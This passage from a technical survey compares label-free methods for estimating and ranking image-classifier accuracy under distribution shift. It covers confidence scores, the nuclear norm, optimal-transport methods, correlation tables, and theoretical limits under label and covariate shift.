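The best proxy also changes with the task. Effective invariance, which compares predictions on an image and a rotated copy, was worse than average confidence at ordering test sets for both networks that Liu and colleagues tried, but it is better at ranking models on all six test sets. This is probably because it depends on whether a model's predictions are stable, so overconfidence alone can't raise the score as much.

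Deng, Gould and Zheng had already tested effective invariance on both tasks in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization* (2022). Across 150 ImageNet models, the rotation-based version had rank correlations above 0.875. On ImageNet-A and strongly blurred images, where 83 of the models were less than 20% accurate, the correlations for the rotation and greyscale versions ranged from 0.703 to 0.858.

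They also tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions for an image and its copy. It correlated with accuracy at −0.861 on one test set, but only between −0.297 and 0.131 on three others. When a model's probabilities are nearly flat for both versions, the divergence is small even if the predicted class changes.

Vicinal averaging raised all 25 correlations on the five test sets other than ImageNet-V2, by 0.042 on average. The gains were largest on ImageNet-R, where the correlations for average confidence and both invariance scores rose by more than 0.11. The same method had made almost no difference when used to order the 95 corrupted sets for one model.

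On ImageNet-R, the altered copies seem to matter more than the averaging. When Liu and colleagues measured similarity on the original images instead of rotated copies, four of the five proxies did worse than with no averaging, and thresholded confidence dropped from 0.887 to 0.786. But on ImageNet-A, the original images worked almost as well as rotated ones. The method also failed for one proxy on iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, lowering the correlation of consistency invariance from 0.258 to 0.180.

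### Twelve proxies on three benchmarks

Deng and colleagues ranked models with the same twelve proxies they had used to order test sets. Their ImageNet pool contains 180 ordinary classifiers and 90 vision-language models. The test sets form three groups. The ImageNet group has the same six sets as above, and the CIFAR-10 group has three newly collected sets and one with Gaussian noise at severity five. The group they call WILDS contains Camelyon17 (tumour detection in tissue slides), iWildCam and DomainNet, a collection of images in different styles. The table gives average Spearman correlations, with signs reversed for the two distances so that higher is always better.

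| Proxy | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | WILDS | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear norm | 0.935 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.883 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 0.879 | 0.850 | 0.814 | 0.848 |
| SoftmaxCorr | 0.949 | 0.886 | 0.701 | 0.845 |
| Class transport distance | 0.649 | 0.907 | 0.761 | 0.772 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 0.942 | 0.788 | 0.551 | 0.760 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.935 | 0.753 | 0.547 | 0.746 |
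| Information maximisation | 0.796 | 0.815 | 0.421 | 0.677 |
| MaNo | 0.801 | 0.623 | 0.576 | 0.667 |
| Average confidence | 0.809 | 0.592 | 0.567 | 0.656 |
| Negative entropy | 0.665 | 0.553 | 0.523 | 0.580 |
| ClassEntropy | 0.485 | 0.836 | 0.266 | 0.529 |
| Average energy | 0.290 | 0.441 | 0.390 | 0.374 |

The averages for class transport distance and average energy are calculated from the results on individual test sets, because some of the published averages don't match those results. The overall column weights the three groups equally.

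SoftmaxCorr and thresholded confidence do best on ImageNet, with the difference of confidences and the nuclear norm close behind. The nuclear norm has the best overall average because it never does very badly. Its lowest correlation on any of the 13 test sets is 0.727, while every other proxy falls below 0.7 at least once.

Results for the two tasks differ most on the noisy CIFAR-10 images. Average confidence had a rank correlation of 0.982 with one network's accuracy across the 95 corrupted CIFAR-10 sets. Across models on this single noisy set, the correlation is 0.049, little better than a random ranking. Thresholded confidence reaches 0.220 and the difference of confidences 0.228. Noise probably makes some networks' predictions collapse into a few classes much more than others'. Scores that account for this collapse do far better, with 0.939 for the nuclear norm and 0.959 for class transport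 distance.

Average energy is the weakest proxy overall, with a correlation of −0.230 on ImageNet-V2. The overall level of one model's logits may stay fairly stable across test sets, but two models can have very different levels for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Tu and colleagues ran into the same problem when they computed SoftmaxCorr from logits instead of probabilities. They found no clear correlation with accuracy and suspected that the logits of different models have very different ranges.

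Thresholded confidence falls from 0.942 on ImageNet to 0.551 on WILDS. Average confidence, which uses no threshold, also falls, from 0.809 to 0.567, so the explanation Deng and colleagues give for the first drop, that thresholds no longer fit the new data, can't be the whole one. Most of the drop comes from Camelyon17, where thresholded confidence scores 0.111 and average confidence 0.192, compared with 0.835 and 0.912 on iWildCam. Confidence itself seems to carry little information about which tumour classifier is best.

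Class imbalance causes a different failure on iWildCam, where some animals are much more common than others. ClassEntropy has a correlation of −0.415 there and information maximisation −0.190, so both tend to rank the worse models higher. The nuclear norm still has a correlation of 0.876.

### Source accuracy as a baseline

A user with labelled source data can rank models by their source accuracy without looking at the new images. Tu and colleagues included this baseline for a pool of 173 ImageNet classifiers and 89 vision-language models. Its rank correlation averaged 0.627 over the six ImageNet test sets, including 0.954 on ImageNet-V2 and 0.452 on ImageNet-R, and was −0.021 on Camelyon17.

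Source accuracy is a hard baseline to beat when the new images closely resemble the source data. SoftmaxCorr scored below it on ImageNet-V2, with 0.921, and on a newly collected version of CIFAR-10 called CIFAR-10.2, with 0.894 against 0.983. Thresholded confidence and the difference of confidences both use source accuracy, and therefore source labels, in their formulas. This helps explain their correlations of about 0.99 on ImageNet-V2.

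Sun and colleagues introduced the problem of ranking models in unlabelled environments in 2021 because labelling images from every new environment is expensive. For their 280 networks that recognise people across cameras, source accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.320 with accuracy in the new environment. Using other labelled collections as stand-ins gave correlations of 0.529, 0.778 and 0.816, the highest from a computer-generated collection. Stand-ins are harder to find for image classification because they must be labelled with the same classes as the images they replace.

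Tu and colleagues tested a large vision-language model as a substitute for labels, ranking models by how often they disagreed with it. The correlations on six test sets ranged from −0.379 to 0.746. This method can rank a model low for being right where the vision-language model is wrong. SoftmaxCorr takes only the average prediction from the vision-language model, which it uses to estimate class proportions. Its correlations on the same sets ranged from 0.740 to 0.963.

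All these correlations also depend on which models are in the pool. On iWildCam, Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.445 for average confidence, and Deng and colleagues found 0.912. The first study used 35 ResNet-50 models trained with different methods. The second used 66 models with various architectures and learning rates, and measured performance with an F1 score that weights every class equally. On ImageNet-R, the correlation for average confidence was 0.625 in one study and 0.828 in the other. A small difference between the correlations of two proxies reported in different papers is therefore no reason to prefer one proxy.

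### Multimodal models that answer questions

Large multimodal models write answers to questions about images, so they have no fixed list of classes. *Ranked from Within* (Tu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) ranks 47 of them without labels: 32 models from different families on nine question-answering benchmarks and, separately, 15 variants of LLaVA on four of these benchmarks.

Such a model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each. The most useful scores came from these probabilities. One is the negative log of the probability of the least likely token in an answer. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, its score is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$. A higher average score over all questions should mean a less accurate model.

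This score's rank correlation with accuracy averaged 0.76, ignoring the sign. The average was 0.60 for accuracy on another benchmark and 0.63 for thresholded confidence. The results varied between benchmarks, from 0.49 on college-level questions to 0.94 on questions about charts. Entropy did slightly worse than this score, averaging 0.70 for the least certain token. Tu and colleagues suggest that vocabulary size is the reason, since one model has 32,000 tokens and another has 257,000. Like the level of the logits, vocabulary size is constant for one model but differs between models.

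Ranking the LLaVA variants was much harder on some benchmarks than on others. The least-likely-token score had a correlation of 0.97 on questions about text in images, where the variants' accuracies differed by more than 20 points. On science diagrams, where they differed by only 4 points, the correlation was 0.29. Someone choosing between versions of the same model will often face a gap this small, although a wrong choice then loses less accuracy.

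Labelling 50 questions worked about as well as the label-free score, giving better rankings on two of four benchmarks and worse ones on the other two. Tu and colleagues call the label-free score more stable, based mainly on the college-level questions, where it reached 0.56 and the labels 0.35. For a single new benchmark, labelling 50 questions may be little enough work to make the label-free score unnecessary, or at least to provide a check on it.

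### Six chest X-ray models

In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (August 2026), Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante ranked five medical models and the general-purpose CLIP by how well they would detect pneumonia at a new hospital. They used labelled X-rays from each of three source collections in turn and always tested on a fourth, PadChest.

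Their score measures how cleanly a model separates the two classes.

1. Sort the unlabelled images by the model's predicted probability of pneumonia and divide them into equal groups.
2. Label a whole group "healthy", add the same number of source images with pneumonia, and train a small classifier on the two.
3. Label the same group "pneumonia", add healthy source images, and train another.
4. Test both classifiers on held-out source images. A large difference in performance suggests that the group really contains mostly one class.

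The final score combines these differences over all groups. It needs no labels from the new hospital but does need labelled source images.

With a small classifier trained on top of each model, the score had a rank correlation of 0.943 with measured performance for all three sources. Without that training, the correlation ranged from 0.714 to 0.943. Ranking the models by their performance on held-out source images was often as good or better. With ten groups, the label-free score ranked the models better than this in two of six comparisons, worse in three and equally well in one.

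Larrea and colleagues argue that their score is most useful when labels are scarce. With only 50 held-out images from the largest source, the score had an average correlation of 0.683, compared with 0.605 for source performance. But the number of training images stayed fixed at about 30,000, and the score also used their labels. A hospital with that many labels could hold out more of them for testing.

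Six models also limit what any correlation can show. For six items, Spearman's formula reduces to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{35}\sum_{i=1}^{6} d_i^2$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. Swapping one pair of neighbours gives 0.943, the highest value below 1, and swapping two separate pairs gives 0.886. Of the 720 possible orders, six reach at least 0.943, so a random ranking would do this well 0.8% of the time. That is good evidence against pure chance, but the strength of the relation remains very uncertain. The usual approximate 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 0.99. For the same correlation over 140 models, it would run from 0.92 to 0.96.

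Part of the agreement is also easy to achieve. CLIP had no special medical training and came last in all three trained comparisons, as the score predicted. A ranking that puts CLIP last and orders the other five at random has an average correlation of 0.43 and reaches 0.943 about 4% of the time. The three results also aren't equivalent to a test of 18 independent models, because they share the same six models and target hospital.

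## When estimates tested on corruptions hold for other shifts

Suppose a proxy comes within 3 points of a model's accuracy on the 95 ImageNet-C sets, and someone wants to use it on photographs from a new camera or a new country. That step relies on four premises:

1. The new images belong to the same classes.
2. The classes occur in similar proportions.
3. The right label for a given image has not changed.
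4. A given value of the proxy still corresponds to the same accuracy.

Every ImageNet-C set contains the same labelled photographs, so the classes, their proportions and the labels cannot differ between sets. Experiments on these sets therefore test only whether the proxy's relation to accuracy holds from one corruption to another.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Imagine a test set on which a model answers "mug" for 40% of the images. On the other images it is right for 40% of the whole set and wrong for 20%. If the people who own the collection call those objects mugs, accuracy is 80%. If they call them cups, accuracy is 40%. The images and the model's outputs are identical in both cases, so any label-free method must return the same estimate $a$. Its two possible errors satisfy

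$$|a-80| + |a-40| \ge 40$$

and at least one of them is 20 points or more. Guessing 60% achieves this limit, and no method can do better in the worse of the two cases. More unlabelled images of the same kind would not help.

Garg and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose we know the full source distribution, including labels, and the exact distribution of the unlabelled target images. We can then work out the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier only if this knowledge also determines the probability of each label for each target image. If two different sets of label probabilities both fit what we know, consider a classifier that picks, for each image, the class whose probability under the first set exceeds its probability under the second by the most. Its accuracy is higher under the first set, but we cannot tell which set is true, so we cannot determine its accuracy. Estimating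 accuracy for any classifier is therefore as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

Two common assumptions supply the missing information. Under covariate shift, the label probabilities for a given image stay the same, and every kind of target image also occurs in the source data. We can then reweight the labelled source images to match the target. If a model is 95% accurate on easy images and 55% on hard ones, and the share of hard images rises from 50% to 80%, its accuracy falls from 75% to 63%. Under label shift, the class proportions change but the images within each class look the same, so we reweight the classes instead.

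ImageNet-C satisfies neither assumption in full. A clean validation set contains nothing that looks like noise at severity five, so no reweighting of clean photographs can represent it. The labels and class proportions stay fixed, but that alone does not justify an estimate. The proxies work on the pool because networks fail on damaged images in a regular way, which researchers have observed but not derived.

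It is also impossible to tell from the data which assumption applies. Garg and colleagues give an example with two classes, each a bell curve on a line, whose proportions change between source and target. With centres at −1 and 1, unit variance, equal classes in the source and a 90:10 mixture in the target, a classifier that always predicts the first class is 90% accurate under label shift and about 72% accurate under covariate shift. The unlabelled data are the same in both cases. A classifier that splits the line at zero is 84% accurate under either assumption, so Garg and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they say that the two accuracies differ for every classifier. Still, a method that has to work for any classifier can't rely on the two accuracies being equal.

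Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, reach a similar limit for a different task. A prediction set lists several plausible labels for an image, and they want the list to contain the right label at least 90% of the time in every class. They construct two target distributions with the same source data and the same unlabelled images. In one, some images on which the model gives class $c$ a poor score belong to class $c$, so the lists have to be longer. A label-free rule behaves identically in both cases, so if it is reliable in both, its lists are needlessly long in one. The theorem concerns prediction sets rather than accuracy, but accuracy estimation faces the same obstacle. Both tasks can avoid it by assuming covariate shift, label shift or some other link between source and target, or by collecting target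 labels.

Many labels can be needed for this purpose. With 60 classes, Han and colleagues' procedure needs at least 74 labelled examples per class, 4,440 in all, before it gives a usable threshold for every class at 95% confidence. Estimating overall accuracy takes far fewer, since labelling 400 randomly chosen examples gives a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points.

### New classes

Real test sets rarely contain exactly the classes a model was trained on. ImageNet-R covers 200 of the ImageNet classes and ObjectNet shares 113, so Deng and colleagues keep only the logits for the shared classes when evaluating on either dataset. The model's classes then match the test set's, as the estimates assume, but this requires knowing which classes are present.

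Unknown classes are harder to deal with. If 10% of the images show objects outside the model's list of classes, every prediction on them is wrong, and a model that is 80% accurate on the rest has an overall accuracy of 72%. If the model is well calibrated on the familiar images and has an average confidence of 0.6 on the others, average confidence gives an estimate of 78%. Scores based on class counts may also miss the problem if the model spreads its predictions for the unfamiliar objects evenly over its classes. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection try to find and remove such images, a separate task from estimating accuracy on the rest.

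### Changed class proportions

Deng and colleagues tested this premise by making the classes of ImageNet-C unequal in size. Class sizes fell exponentially from the most common class to the rarest. Judged against lines fitted on the balanced sets, the confidence scores remained reliable at every level of imbalance, but the combined measures became less reliable once the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many images as the most common.

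Calculating the scores for a perfect, fully confident classifier shows how much of this comes from the imbalance itself. The classifier's accuracy and average confidence are both 100% at every ratio, but the other scores change because they are calculated as if the true class proportions were a sign of error.

| Rarest class relative to most common | Error that COT reports with equal quotas | Nuclear norm score |
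|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3% | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 11% | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 19% | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 27% | 0.95 |

Someone who knows the class proportions of the new data can avoid some of this error by subsampling the labelled corrupted sets to match and refitting the line. Deng and colleagues also suggest replacing the uniform reference with estimated class proportions.

But this experiment is an easy test for the confidence scores. With 1,000 classes, dropping examples from some of them probably removes right and wrong predictions in similar proportions, so neither accuracy nor confidence changes much. This need not hold with two classes. Suppose a model detects fluid around the lungs in 70% of the patients who have it and raises a false alarm for 10% of those who don't. At its training hospital, 38% of patients have the condition, so 81% of its positive predictions and 83% of its negative ones are correct.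 Suppose also that its confidence scores match these rates exactly.

| Share of patients with the condition | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 0.83 |
| 38% | 82% | 0.82 |
| 95% | 71% | 0.82 |

Average confidence barely changes while accuracy varies by 18 points. At a prevalence of 95%, only 14% of the negative predictions are correct, but the model's confidence in them is still 0.83.

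In *Label-free estimation of clinically relevant performance metrics under distribution shifts*, Flühmann, Bissoto and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test on real chest X-rays. They repeatedly drew 1,000 images from a collection in which 38% of the patients had the condition, varying its prevalence in the samples from 5% to 95%. Average confidence, thresholded confidence and the difference of confidences all became less accurate as the prevalence moved away from its original value. They also built versions with separate thresholds or corrections for positive and negative predictions. These tracked changes in precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, better than the plain versions, but still with large errors.

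If prevalence is the only thing that changes, the unlabelled predictions are enough to correct for it. In the example, a hospital where the model flags 67% of patients must have a prevalence $\pi$ that satisfies

$$0.7\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi) = 0.67$$

which gives 95%, and from that the accuracy of 71%. But the correction relies entirely on the label-shift assumption. Suppose a blurry scanner hides the fluid, and the model flags only 10% of patients. The same equation gives a prevalence of zero and an accuracy of 90%. If 38% of the patients still have the condition, accuracy is at most 72%, because the model misses at least 28% of all patients.

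### Changed labels and faulty data

The correct label of a corrupted photograph is known. In other settings, the way an input is recorded can change how it relates to the label. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* studies this with tables of customer data, using a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. Low listening activity is a warning sign. Recorded activity can fall because people listen less, in which case more of them will leave. It can also fall because a faulty database join fills in zeros for people who listen as much as before.

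The experiment simulated each cause separately and then together. It compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The first assumes the population has changed and reweights labelled customers to match the new records. The second assumes only the recording has changed, so it uses optimal transport to pair new records with labelled old ones and keeps the old labels. This second method works on the customers' features and is unrelated to COT. The table gives average absolute errors on the F1 scale from 0 to 1.

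| What changed | Assume no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listen less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records read zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method works when its assumption is right. If the assumption is wrong, or if both causes are present, the method does worse than assuming no change.

The proposed remedy is to reproduce the known fault in old labelled records, then weight those records to match the new population, using only features that the fault has not affected. Across twelve tabular datasets with simulated missing values, this gave an average error of 1.70 points in estimated accuracy, compared with 2.55 for reweighting alone and 3.38 for assuming no change. The method requires knowing what the fault is. In a twelve-week simulation of the music service, it also missed a sharp drop in performance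 in week 8, when the share of people leaving nearly doubled.

These faults were simulated and the data were not images, but the distinction is useful for cameras too. Dark frames may come from more driving at night or from a failing sensor. Darkening labelled daytime photographs would imitate the failing sensor, but imitating the change in driving would require labelled photographs taken at night, which may show different things. Like the darkened photographs, ImageNet-C changes how a scene is recorded but never which scenes occur. A method's success on the pool is therefore better evidence that it will work under a sensor fault than in a new environment.

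### Whether the proxy keeps its relation to accuracy

The relation between proxy and accuracy may change even when the classes, proportions and labels stay the same. To test this, Deng and colleagues fitted lines relating each proxy to DenseNet's accuracy on ImageNet-C, then plotted six real test sets against them: three versions of ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet. All six fell close to the line for the nuclear norm, but ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet fell further from the lines for thresholded confidence and difference of confidences. Nuclear norm lines fitted on corrupted photographs also held for newly collected CIFAR-10 images and for paintings of birds from the same classes as the photographs. Other proxies tended to underestimate accuracy on the harder of these sets.

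This is encouraging for the nuclear norm, but the evidence consists of plots for one network per pool, with no errors reported in percentage points. The ImageNet network is DenseNet, on which the confidence scores also fit the corrupted sets well. ConvNeXt would have been a more demanding test because the confidence scores failed on it.

Li and colleagues measured errors in points under both kinds of shift, without fitting lines. Each cell below gives the average error under corruption, then under natural shift. For ImageNet and CIFAR, the natural sets are new collections such as ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-10.1. The last four rows use broader classes made by grouping ImageNet classes, and their natural shift introduces subtypes that were missing from training. For example, a model trained on some dog breeds might be tested on others.

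| Test | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence | COT | COTT | FRAP with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 8.14 → 5.81 | 2.57 → 2.45 | 2.67 → 3.38 | 2.14 → 1.91 | 4.76 → 2.16 |
| 200-class ImageNet | 7.99 → 12.51 | 3.36 → 7.17 | 3.02 → 7.04 | 4.38 → 3.50 | 9.98 → 7.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.17 → 11.54 | 14.11 → 12.00 | 8.99 → 11.17 | 9.56 → 11.96 | 3.24 → 2.14 |
| CIFAR-100 | 21.26 → 13.02 | 19.48 → 12.65 | 13.73 → 12.37 | 13.66 → 12.72 | 11.42 → 4.00 |
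| Living-17 | 8.96 → 22.11 | 5.35 → 11.11 | 3.44 → 13.94 | 4.09 → 7.75 | 8.55 → 5.37 |
| Nonliving-26 | 9.54 → 19.46 | 6.87 → 9.70 | 3.18 → 11.34 | 3.72 → 5.83 | 9.30 → 6.66 |
| Entity-13 | 10.95 → 19.25 | 5.91 → 10.70 | 4.14 → 10.22 | 3.14 → 5.76 | 8.29 → 5.90 |
| Entity-30 | 10.93 → 19.87 | 5.62 → 10.10 | 3.85 → 11.15 | 2.30 → 5.93 | 6.94 → 5.54 |

On ImageNet and both CIFAR collections, average confidence estimated accuracy better on the natural test sets than on the corrupted ones, perhaps because a new collection gathered like the old one is a milder change than heavy noise. On Living-17, however, its error rose from 8.96 to 22.11 points when the test images showed subtypes the network had never seen. A network may assign an unseen subtype to the wrong class, and its confidence may stay high because the image is still sharp.

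These figures suggest that, if nearly all the errors of average confidence are overestimates, a line fitted on corruptions would subtract about 8 points on ImageNet. Average confidence is only about 6 points too high on the natural sets, so the corrected estimate would be roughly 2 points too low. This may be why Deng and colleagues saw underestimates on some real sets even though networks are usually overconfident. On Living-17 the line would subtract about 9 points from an estimate that is 22 points too high, leaving it about 13 points too high. The exact correction depends on the score, but the errors go in opposite directions, so no fixed safety margin covers both.

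The order of the methods also changes. COT was more accurate than thresholded confidence on all four corrupted versions of the grouped collections, but less accurate on three of the four natural ones. COT's class quotas help when mistakes are concentrated in a few classes, as they often are under noise. New subtypes probably spread the mistakes more evenly across classes. COTT degraded less than COT, though its error still rose on all four natural versions.

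FRAP with CLIP did better under natural shift in every row. CLIP has probably seen many of the subtypes that the classifier has not seen, whereas heavy corruption hurts both models. A comparison on ImageNet-C alone would have ranked FRAP behind COT, COTT and thresholded confidence, and not shown its main strength.

COT's quotas hurt its accuracy on a collection of satellite images, where it was off by 8.02 points and COTT by 8.76, compared with 4.00 for average confidence. A change in how common each type of land use is would produce this result. On handwritten digits, average confidence was off by 1.97 points and COTT by 13.81.

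Han and colleagues found a similar contrast between corruption and a change of sensor. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, prediction sets with one shared threshold included the right label only 39% of the time in the worst class. Separate thresholds for each class, learned from source data, raised this to 67%. They then trained on human movement data from one sensor and tested on data from another. The sets included the right label about half the time overall and almost never in the worst class, and separate thresholds made no real difference. The source thresholds gave no advance indication of whether separate thresholds would help.

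Flühmann and colleagues trained classifiers for three chest conditions on each of three X-ray collections. Averaged over the methods, the estimated accuracy was off by 0.7 points on held-out images from the same collection and by about 5 points on the other two collections. They also drew white bars on the X-rays so that the bars indicated the correct diagnosis in 80% of the training images. When the bars were misleading more often, all the estimates fell along with accuracy, but not far enough.

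Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, used recordings from a coastal radar over three days of changing seas. They trained eight detectors, each on one recording of about a minute, and estimated each detector's error rate on the 70 others. They averaged the estimation errors within bands of similar true error rate and then across the bands, so that the many calm recordings would not dominate. For separating targets from sea clutter, the confidence methods were off by 27 to 32 points, while two optimal-transport methods with the same formulas as COT and COTT were off by 3.8 and 2.2. With five classes, the errors rose to between 31 and 38 points for the confidence methods and to 9.5 and 6.2 for the transport methods.

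COT did very well on the radar shift, which nobody simulated, after doing badly on new animal subtypes. The radar experiment favoured COT in one respect, because Zang and colleagues assume the same classes in nearly the same proportions throughout. Rough water changes the background but not the set of objects, so it is more like a corruption than a new environment. They found that the error of average confidence grew as the predicted class proportions moved away from the true ones, while COT's error showed no such trend.

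Confidence methods also did badly when Pham and colleagues tested transfers between image collections, using five networks that were not used to train their own method. The difference of confidences was off by 16.55 points on average and thresholded confidence by 17.49, and both systematically overestimated accuracy. Li and colleagues found an error of only 2.45 points for thresholded confidence on the natural ImageNet sets. The same formula can have seven times as large an error when the collections and networks change, so its error on one benchmark is a poor guide to its error on another.

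MetaEvaluator's error on these transfers was 3.76 points. It has an advantage over the confidence methods because it adapts to each new network on labelled reference sets, while they use only source validation data. Two simpler baselines also use the labelled sets. Averaging the network's accuracy over the reference sets most similar to the test set gave an error of 9.74 points, and regression on the Fréchet distance gave 11.80. The labelled sets alone therefore account for more than half of MetaEvaluator's improvement over thresholded confidence, and the shared network accounts for the rest.

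MetaEvaluator's accuracy also depends on the context vector, the small set of numbers it fits for each model. In a separate comparison, adapting only this vector to each new model gave an error of 3.26 points, while a standard meta-learning method that adapts all the weights gave 11.63. Pham and colleagues report similar errors outside image classification, with 3.66 points for models that write database queries and 4.71 for large models that return only text.

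MetaEvaluator was trained on edited photographs that cover more kinds of change than ImageNet-C does, which may be why its estimates also held for other collections.
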